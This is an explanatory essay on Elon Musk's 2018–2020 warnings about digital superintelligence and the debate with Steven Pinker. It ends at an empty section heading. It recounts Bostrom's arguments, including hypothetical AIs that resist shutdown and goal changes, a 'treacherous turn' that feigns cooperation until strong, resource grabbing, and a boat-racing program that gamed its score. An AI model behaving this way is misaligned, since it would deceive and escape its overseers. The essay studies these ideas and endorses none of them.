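# Elon Musk's warnings about digital superintelligence, 2018–2020, and how they fit his other views on AI

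## What is digital superintelligence, and what had Musk said about AI before 2018?

Elon Musk heads the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Between 2018 and 2020 he repeatedly said that artificial intelligence (AI) far smarter than people was the greatest danger facing humanity. He usually called this kind of AI "digital superintelligence", a phrase he had used in public since 2014. He did not think the software in a self-driving car posed that danger, and he wanted governments to regulate the field before a disaster happened. By 2018 he had also funded AI safety research, helped to found an AI laboratory and fallen out with the head of Facebook over the subject.

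### The vocabulary

Narrow AI, which Musk also called "functional" AI, does one kind of task, such as filtering junk email, driving a car or playing the board game Go. Improving a spam filter doesn't enable it to do other kinds of tasks. General AI, or AGI, would do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person does, like a capable new colleague who can write a letter, learn the accounting software and work out why a customer is angry. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes this ability as common sense together with learning, reasoning and planning across many domains.

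Digital superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. A pocket calculator already has that kind of lead over everyone alive, but only in arithmetic, while a superintelligence would also have it in engineering, law and persuasion. The Oxford Martin School's page for Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates this with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

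An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plane crash is not an existential risk, because society carries on and investigators can find the fault, whereas nobody would be left to investigate an asteroid impact that killed everyone.

The last term, utility function, matters most to Musk's early warnings. It is a rule that scores outcomes, and the system acts to reach those with the highest score. For example, a satnav set to "fastest route" scores routes by travel time, so it will send a driver past a school at home time to save one minute, because the score gives no weight to the children. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a real case in which researchers trained a system to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game. The system won them by spinning in circles,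 hitting walls and ramming other boats.

### The argument Musk recommended

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book came out in July 2014, and Musk recommended it on Twitter within about a month. The book centers on two claims that Bostrom had already stated exactly in his article *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, found little difference between the book's arguments and the article's.

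The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill doesn't determine which ends to pursue. A brilliant machine could have the sole final goal of calculating more decimals of pi, and Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

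Bostrom says a machine could plan superbly yet lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. This is his reply to many people's first reaction, which is that anything so clever would see that killing people for the sake of pi is wrong. He doesn't need to deny that moral facts exist, or even that a fully rational being would act on them. The reply works, but partly because he defines intelligence so narrowly. It shows that a clever machine with an alien goal is possible, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

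The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The pi machine, for example, has a reason to stay on because it would calculate fewer decimals if someone switched it off. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from rewriting its goal, because its future self would no longer try to calculate pi. It has a reason to seek more computers, better technology and a better mind because each would help it calculate more decimals. The machine would have these reasons even if it had no hatred of people or survival instinct.

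Even a modest goal may not stop a machine from gathering more and more resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep checking its work to raise the odds that the count is right, and it can keep gathering resources for those checks as long as it has nothing more valuable to do.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, lists a further premise, that the machine must be able to take control of the earth's resources, including people. Without it, the two theses describe a machine with bad motives but no power to act on them. Bostrom's explanation of how a machine could gain that power starts from a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work would design better machines than humans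 can, and those would design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". On this account, AI progress may not even slow down at human level.

A passage in the book, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (Bostrom, 2014), bears directly on Musk's distinction between self-driving cars and superintelligence. In its scenario, automated cars crash less as their software improves, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a general system, see it behave better and better, and release it. The inference fails because a system that achieves its goal by cooperating while it is weak may not need to cooperate once it is strong. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives good answers and earns money until it can produce that happiness by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous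 turn". If he is right, a good safety record for narrow AI is poor evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

The argument has weaknesses, some of which Bostrom acknowledges. An agent may have much less reason to grab resources if it lacks technology that makes this easy, or if it has rivals of similar power. Knowing that an agent has such reasons also isn't enough to predict what it will do. The philosopher Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis relies on the idea that resources or survival "promote" a goal, and so needs an account of what promoting a goal is. These objections limit the argument's reach, but they don't refute the modest claim that builders cannot count on intelligence to bring good aims with it, which is most of what Musk took from the book.

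### From a tweet to a laboratory, 2014 to 2016

Musk's first remarks about AI were half joking. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field, and he brought up the *Terminator* films. Asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know. This account comes from a chronology by the website Emerj, whose editor had looked for Musk's actual words and kept finding reporters who quoted other reporters.

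At the start of August he posted two tweets. One recommended Bostrom's book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The other hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the real operating system.)

That October, at a Vanity Fair conference in San Francisco, Musk explained how AI could become dangerous. Fortune (2014) reported that he worried about a machine that repeatedly improves itself and has a utility function harmful to humanity. His example, similar to Bostrom's pi machine, was a spam filter that decides the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of humans. The crowd laughed, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* (2014).

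Later that month, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field, and his answer made headlines. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* prints the whole answer, which is more hedged than the headline. Musk said that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was probably AI, and that he was "increasingly inclined" to favour some national and international oversight. He then compared AI research to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it "doesn't work out". By then Musk had also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

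Some people in technology thought Musk had his priorities wrong. The investor Roger McNamee, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, called worrying about AI irrelevant next to government surveillance, unwinnable wars and pollution. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, tried to change Musk's mind over dinner at his home in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014. He was joined by two other Facebook executives and two of the company's top AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, who ran its AI lab. Metz reports that they failed to persuade Musk. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk told the table, as LeCun remembered it. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The people at the dinner might have found this odd, but it was consistent with Musk's distinction between narrow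 AI, which includes driving systems, and digital superintelligence.

In January 2015 Musk, concerned about AI, donated $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit, for a worldwide research programme, according to the announcement reproduced in Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy reports that the institute planned to give out about $6 million in a first round, spread evenly over three years. Nearly 300 applicants applied, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than the institute could fund. The 37 winning projects included methods for AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing them, a study of human control over weapons, and work on the economic effects of AI. Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier call for proposals intended to fund mainstream academics on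 the subject, but warned that the research might not prove useful.

Two months after the gift, at the Boao Forum in China, Musk compared AI to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain. He wanted "vastly more effort" to go into safety than into advancing AI, though he said he did not oppose advancing it.

By the end of that year Musk was helping to advance AI. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with Musk and the investor Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI described the AI of the day as impressive but narrow, and expected that in the extreme case it would reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task. Funders had together committed $1 billion. Musk contributed $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The copy of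 the statement in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, says that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the word "safely" is now missing from the version on OpenAI's own page.

Musk gave his clearest account of the danger in Werner Herzog's 2016 documentary *Lo and Behold*. In a clip that Fortune (2016) transcribed, he says the biggest risk is that AI will follow the will of people who "establish its utility function" without thinking it through, not that it will develop a will of its own. In his example, a hedge fund tells its AI to maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys shares in arms makers and starts a war. That AI does just what its owners asked, which differs from the usual summary of Musk's view, including Metz's, that smart machines could turn against their makers.

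### Asilomar, the governors and Zuckerberg, 2017

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar, California, for a conference that Musk helped sponsor. The schedule in Conn (2017), *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists him on a nine-person panel about superintelligence alongside Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The moderator asked each panellist whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until Musk, who said "No" and got a laugh because everyone in the room knew what he thought. He then said humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation. When someone asked how people could live alongside superintelligent machines, he proposed a direct connection between brains and computers. Within months he had unveiled Neuralink, a company backed by $100 million, to build one.

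Musk still distinguished between the two kinds of AI. In Dubai that February, he described self-driving cars as a benefit at most about ten years away, and said general AI could be both humanity's greatest helper and its greatest threat.

Musk's most prominent speech of the period again failed to separate the risks that require a superintelligence from those that don't. He gave it on 15 July 2017 to the National Governors Association, the body of US state governors. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) quotes him calling AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and reports that he asked for regulation ahead of any disaster. The transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* gives his reasoning, which was that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some of the people in a society, while AI threatened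 the whole of it. But within a few minutes he also talked about robots killing people in the street, robots taking every job and, in Morris's account, an AI that starts a war with fake news and spoofed emails to raise the price of defence shares.

The experts who replied that week also addressed different points. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected their answers. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the existential worry a distraction from concerns about jobs and weapons. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, cited his own survey of 300 leading researchers, most of whom thought machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away. He still wanted immediate regulation of what he called the "stupid AI" already in use. The author Martin Ford considered Musk's concerns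 legitimate but put the danger at least 30 to 50 years away. Walsh and Ford mainly disputed the date. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford said that machines have no values apart from human ones. Musk had told Herzog something similar, but he took it as grounds for alarm. None of the experts discussed Bostrom's two theses.

Later in July, Zuckerberg responded in a live video from his backyard barbecue. He called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible" and said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios". He thought panic at such an early stage could deprive the world of the benefits of self-driving cars and better health care. Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". The exchange did not advance the debate, because Zuckerberg was defending narrow AI, which Musk was himself putting into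 cars, and Musk answered with a remark about Zuckerberg. Hassabis, who had sat on the Asilomar panel and was building the kind of system in dispute, told Metz that he found both men's views extreme.

### Musk in early 2018, and the record of his words

The public then knew Musk mainly as a maker of cars and rockets. Bronner (2017), in *Watch and Read the Transcript of Elon Musk's 'Boring' TED Talk*, lists four companies under him: Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and the Boring Company, a tunnelling venture. He was not an AI researcher, though few people outside the field had spent as much money on it. Legum (2026), in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, recounts that he left OpenAI's board in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's AI work.

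The records of Musk's statements from 2018 to 2020 vary in how reliable and complete they are. A tweet gives his exact words but almost no context. Talks and podcasts usually survive on video, and sometimes in a full transcript like the one in Stanford eCorner's *Elon Musk's Vision for the Future* (2015). A newspaper interview includes only what the reporter chose to print. Recollections are less reliable, and the line from the 2014 dinner depends on what LeCun remembered more than three years later. In April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Musk told a jury that OpenAI existed because Google co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "specieist". This testimony is better evidence of how Musk explained himself in 2026 than of what he was thinking in 2015.

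Printed versions of Musk's remarks differ in small ways that can change his claims. In Morris's report of the governors' speech, Musk has "access to" the most cutting-edge AI, which sounds like inside knowledge. In the e-Discovery Team transcript he has "exposure to" it, which could mean much less. That transcript is labelled as full, yet it omits the passage about starting a war. The demon remark also appears in two versions. In the press report carried by Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, the attempt to control the demon "didn't work out", in the past tense. Both speeches are on video, which is more authoritative than any printed version.

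## What danger did Musk describe in 2018–2020?

Musk warned of several different dangers under the name "AI" in these years. Some require digital superintelligence, while others were already possible with the technology of 2018. They also differ in whether the machine itself does the harm or people use it to harm each other. The table lists the main ones in order of date.

| Danger | Where Musk described it | Needs superintelligence? | Source of the harm |
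|---|---|---|---|
| A badly chosen goal, such as maximising happiness | SXSW festival, 11 March 2018 | Yes, on the scale Musk imagined | The machine, doing what its builders asked |
| A small group takes over the world | The film *Do You Trust This Computer?*, April 2018 | Yes | The machine's owners |
| An "immortal dictator" | The same film | Yes | The machine |
| AI as a weapon | Joe Rogan's podcast, 7 September 2018 | No | The people using it |
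| AI "outside of human control" | The same podcast | Yes | The machine, if any harm follows |
| A gap in intelligence like that between a person and a cat | Recode interview, 2 November 2018 | Yes | The machine, though Musk named no particular harm |
| Manipulation of social media | Twitter, 26 September 2019 | No | The people using it |

### Harm from the machine

At the 2018 South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Austin, Texas, Musk took questions from Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, and from the audience. One danger he raised was a badly chosen utility function. In PJ Media's paraphrase, he said a superintelligent AI told to maximise human happiness might capture everyone and inject their brains with dopamine and serotonin, chemicals involved in pleasure and mood. The example closely resembles Bostrom's AI that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain. The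 boat-racing program made the same kind of mistake without much intelligence, but only a very capable machine could capture all of humanity.

Musk thought AI should instead "try to maximize the freedom of action of humanity", according to the transcript of Big Think's *Is AI a species-level threat to humanity?*, a video that includes clips of him. This goal rules out drugging people and holding them captive to make them happy, because they would have no freedom of action. But it is still a utility function, and somebody would have to define how to measure that freedom. A machine that counted people's options might stop them from doing anything that reduces those options, such as selling a house or having a child.

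The next month Musk appeared in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, Chris Paine's documentary about AI. Musk paid for the public to watch it free online, according to UKTN's *Elon Musk warns AI could become an 'immortal dictator'* (2018). Von Aue's *Elon Musk Warns A.I. Superintelligence Could Become "Immortal Dictators"* quotes the passage of the film in which he says that AI "doesn't have to be evil to destroy humanity". He compares it to people building a road, who flatten an anthill because it is in the way, not because they hate ants. The AI in this comparison has a goal unrelated to people and gives their survival no weight.

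The film's most famous phrase is "immortal dictator", and news reports disagreed about who the dictator would be. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, reports Musk as saying that whoever develops superintelligence could become one. UKTN describes an AI that authoritarian governments build and that outlasts their leaders. GeekWire describes the dictator as an evil computer. The fullest quotation, in Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, supports GeekWire's account that the AI itself would rule, but not that it would be evil. Musk says that an evil human dictator will at least die, but that "for an AI there would be no death", which would leave people with "an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape". He says in a separate sentence that the developers "could take over the world", and Ducharme combines the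 two statements. The danger UKTN describes is also plausible, but Musk's quoted words don't mention governments.

An "immortal" ruler can still lose power, and in the quotation Musk doesn't explain why people could "never escape" by switching the machine off or changing its goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that the machine would have a motive to resist, and a superintelligent machine might also have the means. Piper (2018), in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that an unfriendly superintelligence would "prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences".

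That September Musk said much the same about control, but did not mention a dictator. He told the podcast host Joe Rogan that AI was "definitely going to be outside of human control", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He explained that people keep building greater intelligence, so the human share of all intelligence will become very small. He said more than once that this was "not necessarily bad". Losing control in this sense means people can no longer put things right, and whether they come to harm depends on what the machine then does.

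In an interview for the technology site Recode, Musk told the journalist Kara Swisher that AI would probably become much smarter than humans, with a gap "similar to that between a person and a cat, maybe bigger". He concluded only that people should be "very careful" about advancing it. Piper discussed the interview in Vox the day it came out.

### Harm from people

Musk's warning about a company or small group that uses superintelligence to take over the world assumes that the group can control it. He told Rogan the opposite, that nobody could. The two claims cannot both be true of the same machine, because its owners could not use it to rule without controlling it. Musk could still reasonably fear both outcomes, because nobody knew which would happen.

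In Paine's film Musk says that the least frightening future he can think of is one with "democratized AI", in which no single group has a monopoly. Spreading the technology would make a takeover by one company harder. It would not protect people from an AI that destroys them because they are in the way of its goal, as in Musk's comparison with ants, and there would be more developers who might give an AI a bad goal. The monopoly Musk had in mind was Google's. He told Swisher on Recode that AI power was strongly concentrated at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, though he added that he had "very high regard" for Larry Page and Demis Hassabis.

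AI weapons don't require superintelligence. Musk told Rogan that people would be very tempted to use AI as a weapon and certainly would. He gave an example in a 2018 television interview, which Axios summarises in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*. Someone could take the face-recognition chip from a phone, fit it to an ordinary drone with a small explosive charge, and send a swarm of these drones to search a building for one person. "No new technology is needed," he said. By Musk's own standard, this weapon isn't an existential risk, because at SXSW he had listed "better weaponry" among the effects of narrow AI, which he said did not threaten the species.

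In the same interview he suggested that propaganda might be a bigger threat than the drones, because AI could watch how people react online and improve a message within milliseconds. He returned to this in a tweet that Fox News' *Elon Musk freaks out about 'advanced AI'* (2019) dates to 26 September 2019. Fox Business' *Elon Musk tweets dire warning on AI and social media* quotes him as writing that if nobody had yet used advanced AI to manipulate social media, "it won't be long". By "advanced" he meant better than "basic bots", a standard far below superintelligence. In a second tweet he called for an investigation of anonymous bots.

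He had given Rogan a reason to expect social media to be vulnerable. He thought these services succeed through "limbic resonance", by stirring up the drives and emotions he associated with the limbic system, an older part of the brain. If he was right, a propagandist would only need to find out what makes people angry or afraid, without having to outwit them.

### From "much smarter" to "dangerous"

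Musk often treated it as obvious that a much smarter AI would be dangerous. In his own comparisons, though, how well animals do depends on what people want and whether the animals are in the way, rather than on the size of the intelligence gap. Cats are much less intelligent than people, but many live comfortably because people like them. Apes are far closer to people in intelligence and have done worse. Musk told Axios that humans had pushed other primates into small corners of the world and into zoos, and that this was "one possible outcome for us". Ants are the least intelligent of the three, and they survive in huge numbers except where someone wants to build a road.

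The cat comparison therefore supports the claim about control better than the claim about danger. A house cat has no say in whether its owner moves house or has it neutered or put down, but it may still have an excellent life.

Musk needs at least three further premises to conclude that digital superintelligence is dangerous. The machine must be able to turn its intelligence into power over the physical world. It must have goals that conflict with human interests or ignore them. And people must be unable to correct it once they notice the problem. A hostile machine without power would only be a nuisance, while a powerful machine without such goals might take good care of people. If people could still correct the machine, they could repair the damage as they do after an ordinary accident.

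Bostrom's argument accounts for some of this. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind. Instrumental convergence explains the resistance to correction. It also explains why a machine's goal could harm people, as the road harms the ants in Musk's anthill story, since even the pi machine would have a use for land and energy that people need. To explain how a machine would gain power, Bostrom relies on the intelligence explosion, a separate claim that someone could reject while accepting both theses.

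He does not give a probability, and Musk's language in 2018 suggested that a bad outcome was much more than a possibility. In the Big Think video, Bill Gates comes closer to what the argument supports when he says that a superintelligence would not necessarily always have the same goals as people, and that this is a reason to worry.

Musk sometimes argued instead from ignorance. In another clip in that video he says that "we just don't know" what will happen once something is substantially more intelligent than a human brain. That is a decent reason for care, especially if we might not get a second chance after a mistake, but it isn't evidence that a bad outcome is more likely than a good one.

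At SXSW, though, he mostly argued about how capable AI was and how fast it was improving, using the game-playing program AlphaGo as his example. An audience member had asked why he disagreed with other experts, and he answered partly by describing their psychology. *Elon Musk: AI is far more dangerous than nukes*, in MedCity News, reports that he called the experts who weren't worried "fools". He said they define themselves by their intelligence, so they dislike the idea that a machine could be smarter. That may have been true of some of them, but it wouldn't make them wrong about the danger. Someone who accepted that machines would become smarter than people could still ask Musk why those machines would do harm.

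### "Far more dangerous than nukes"

Musk's best-known remark of the period comes from the same SXSW session. In Spaceship's edited *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), he says AI is a bigger danger than nuclear warheads "by a lot". He adds that nobody would suggest letting anyone build warheads who wanted to, because "that would be insane", and then says "AI is far more dangerous than nukes".

Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) applies "insane" to the lack of AI oversight instead, and Gonzalez's *Elon Musk Stresses Out Over the Telsa Model 3 and A.I* has a similar version. Musk may well have said both. In the Big Think clip, he goes straight from "nukes" to asking why there is no regulatory oversight, a question missing from Spaceship's edited text. Spaceship's text follows the remark with a prediction of a new dark age, as if AI would cause it. Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns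 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'* reports the dark age separately, as Musk's reason for wanting a colony on Mars. PJ Media's claim that Musk said AI could cause a third world war may come from the same confusion.

Musk did not specify a kind of AI when he compared it with warheads. Syrmopoulos quotes him saying in the same session that narrow AI is not a "species-level risk" and that digital superintelligence is, so the comparison only makes sense for superintelligence.

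Musk had a case that an AI disaster would be worse than a third world war, whether or not it was more likely. He thought such a war might bring a dark age, and he wanted enough people living elsewhere to bring civilisation back afterwards. A superintelligence that treated people like ants might leave no survivors, and it might be able to reach a colony on Mars.

Musk did not make a similar argument about likelihood. He thought another world war would probably happen at some point, but he gave no odds for an AI catastrophe. Thousands of working nuclear warheads also already existed in 2018, while superintelligence did not.

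Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening this century and would kill a quarter of humanity. The expected loss is 20% of a quarter, or 5% of humanity. An AI disaster that killed everyone would match that if it had a 5% chance of happening, and it would need a much higher chance to be "far more dangerous". A lower probability would be enough for someone who also counts future generations, because extinction would prevent them from ever being born. Musk's claim is therefore defensible, but only with a probability he had not given or with great weight on future generations.

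The comparison was also stronger than he needed. He was using it to argue that a public body should check whether developers were working safely, and that argument would hold even if superintelligence were only a tenth as dangerous as warheads. The comparison is weak in another respect, because almost nobody loses anything from a ban on private warheads, whereas AI is useful and everyone developing it has a reason to continue. Preliasco (2018) reports in *Our Last Innovation?* that the safety researcher Allison Duettmann described this pressure at the same festival. More intelligent systems bring advantages in every other field, so when some developers build them, the others have an incentive to do the same.

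### From alarm to fatalism

At SXSW, Musk said that AI "scares the hell out of me". Six months later, Rogan asked him whether AI was one of his main worries. Musk said yes, but less than it used to be, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude". When Rogan later asked what had brought this on, Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but nobody had listened.

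He worried less because he no longer expected to change the outcome, but he did not say that AI had become safer. He had become more pessimistic about controlling it. In March he had said that people must find a way to make sure superintelligence lived in symbiosis with humanity, and Gonzalez reports him saying that if humanity decided to build it, it should do so carefully. In September he told Rogan that "we will not control it", that this was the one thing he was sure of, and that the result could be terrible or great.

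He also seemed to change his mind about which danger was most likely. He told Rogan that on the "on-ramp to serious AI" the danger would be "more humans using it against each other", adding, "I think most likely that will be the danger." Fox Business' *Elon Musk takes a fatalistic view toward AI* left out "most likely", which turned his guess into a definite prediction.

An on-ramp leads onto a motorway, so taken literally, the image means that the fighting between people comes before serious AI arrives and the loss of control comes after. This fits the rest of the conversation, in which Musk later compares the arrival of self-improving AI to the edge of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. On this reading, his remarks are consistent with his warning at SXSW, because they describe an earlier stage of the same process.

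Musk may have meant the stronger claim that misuse by people is the most likely danger overall. That would still be consistent with what he said at SXSW, where he called superintelligence the "single biggest existential crisis" but didn't say it was the most likely harm. He didn't tell Rogan that misuse was the worse danger, which would have contradicted his SXSW statement.

The two stages may be connected, though Musk didn't say so on the podcast. Countries or companies that use AI against each other have a strong reason to build more powerful systems quickly and spend less time checking them. If Duettmann was right about the incentives, conflict in the first stage would make a later loss of control more likely.

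The calm was not permanent either. Piper found the Recode interview in November only "a little less apocalyptic" than his earlier warnings. Musk told Axios that humanity was like children in a playground, and called it "insane" that people worried more about name-calling than about whether AI would destroy them. He also told Rogan that he would rather be "optimistic and wrong, than pessimistic and right", which is more a rule about how to live than a forecast.

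### The odds Musk gave later

By the time Musk launched his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he had reversed part of the argument. In 2018 he had treated the size of the gap between AI and human intelligence as a reason for fear, but Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports his view that a smarter AI is less likely to wipe out humanity. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, counts against this view.

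At the Cannes Lions advertising festival on 19 June 2024, Musk said that he would "generally" agree with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, who put the probability of "something terrible happening" at "10, 20 percent". The quotation comes from The Western Journal, a conservative news site. "Something terrible" could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

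In July 2025, while presenting xAI's chatbot Grok 4, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the chance that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity he*). This is close to the attitude he had described to Rogan.

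The same range came up twice in 2026, both times second-hand. In July an interviewer from *The Economist* asked Musk whether the chance of killer robots bringing down civilisation was still 10–20%, and he did not deny it, according to the Chinese portal Sina's (新浪网) *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026). In the report's headline, Musk advises people to enjoy the journey. On 9 September the Republican senator Ted Cruz said Musk had told him that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) and Guénet's *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire l'humanité* (2026) both reported this. The claim depends on Cruz's memory of a conversation whose date is unclear. Also in September, at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, Musk answered a question about fears of AI by joking that everyone was going to die anyway, according to TRT Haber's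 *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*.

So the range stayed the same while the event it described changed from "something terrible" to the fall of civilisation to the end of humanity. Extinction is only one of the terrible things that might happen, so it must be less likely than "something terrible", unless nothing milder could go wrong.

The later odds of 10–20% are lower than most people would have guessed from Musk's language in 2018. Someone who heard him tell Rogan that it was "not clear" whether AI would be terrible or great might have put the chance of disaster near 50%. If he still believed that nobody would control superintelligence, the later odds imply that he saw at least an 80% chance that humanity would survive an uncontrolled one. In 2018 he had given no reason for such confidence. The lower odds do not undercut the comparison with warheads, because with the invented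 numbers used earlier, a 10–20% chance of extinction is two to four times as bad as the nuclear war.

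## Does the difference between narrow and general AI answer Steven Pinker?

About two weeks before Musk spoke at SXSW, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accused him of not taking his own warnings seriously. Pinker had just published *Enlightenment Now*, which argues that human life has been getting better and that predictions of doom are usually wrong. Musk replied that Pinker had confused two kinds of AI. Musk needed this distinction because he sold cars that partly drove themselves, so he could hardly call all AI a threat to humanity.

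### The exchange

Pinker said on the podcast Geek's Guide to the Galaxy that if Musk were serious about the threat from AI, "he'd stop building those self-driving cars", which Pinker called the first advanced AI that people were going to see. He added that Musk had no fear of a Tesla leaving the road to run over pedestrians, according to *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments* (Morris, 2018). Schilling, in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*, quotes a harsher remark, in which Pinker calls Musk a hypocrite who warns about AI while being "the world's most energetic purveyor of it". Pinker also compared the fear of AI to the fear of the Y2K bug, a date fault that was supposed to crash computers on 1 January 2000. The comparison is weaker than it seems, since programmers had spent years fixing the fault beforehand.

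Pinker used the self-driving car both as evidence that Musk didn't act on his fears and as an example of how engineering normally works. Musk trusted his engineers to build a car that reaches its destination without running anyone over, so by Pinker's reasoning he should also trust the people who build cleverer machines.

Musk answered on Twitter on 27 February 2018 that if "even Pinker" didn't understand the difference between "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" and general AI, "humanity is in deep trouble". He wrote that general AI "*literally* has a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function". His reply addresses the charge about his conduct but not the question about engineers.

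At SXSW on 11 March, Musk again distinguished narrow AI from digital superintelligence, this time by how much harm each could do. Syrmopoulos quotes him as saying that narrow AI would bring "dislocation… lost jobs… better weaponry" but was not a "species-level risk", whereas digital superintelligence was. The quotation omits some of his words, but Engadget, which had a reporter in the theatre, gives the same contrast. By this standard, a narrow AI weapon that killed a million people would still count as the less serious kind of risk.

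Musk's distinction had also shifted slightly, from narrow versus general AI on Twitter to narrow AI versus superintelligence at SXSW. A machine that did most intellectual tasks about as well as an office worker would be general without being superintelligent, and he didn't say how dangerous it would be. In an account of the talk, Preliasco fills this gap by supposing that a machine much better than people at general problem solving could go on to improve itself. This is Good's intelligence explosion, which has to be defended separately.

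In April, Quillette asked Pinker by email about Musk's distinction. He replied in Quillette's *Steven Pinker* (2018) that general AI did not exist and was "probably an incoherent concept". He thought the idea came from taking the scale on which some people are smarter than others and carelessly extending it beyond the smartest human. In his view, intelligence has meaning only in relation to a goal and the knowledge needed to reach it. He added that his case against doom applied to more powerful systems anyway, but he said nothing more about the cars.

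### Was Musk a hypocrite?

Musk's answer about the cars is good, because nothing in a 2018 Tesla could plan against its owner. He could sell driving software while fearing superintelligence without hypocrisy, just as the manager of a nuclear power station can campaign against nuclear weapons.

The comparison with nuclear power also shows where his answer is weak. Inspectors visit power stations because some of the materials and skills used there can also be used to make bombs. Driving software and more general systems likewise use similar methods and chips, and their developers compete for the same researchers. Morris, who thought Pinker's remark "deeply silly", accepted that work on Tesla's Autopilot might contribute something to general AI. Musk's favourite evidence that superintelligence was approaching was AlphaGo, a program that could only play Go. Its successor AlphaGo Zero reached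 a superhuman level in about 70 hours by playing against itself and, as Preliasco notes, could learn other games the same way. If progress in narrow AI is a sign that general AI is coming, work on one can't be wholly separate from work on the other.

OpenAI would also have been a stronger example for Pinker to use. Musk had co-founded it and helped to fund it, and he left its board in the same month as the exchange. If Pinker had asked why someone who feared general AI had funded a laboratory that might build it, Musk could not have answered with the same tweet. But in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book, Pinker writes that as far as he knows "there are no projects to build an AGI", though OpenAI and DeepMind both had that aim.

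Pinker's charge of hypocrisy therefore fails against the product he named, at the time he named it. It might have succeeded if he had named OpenAI instead, and Tesla's later claims about its cars would make this defence of Musk harder.

### Pinker's wider case

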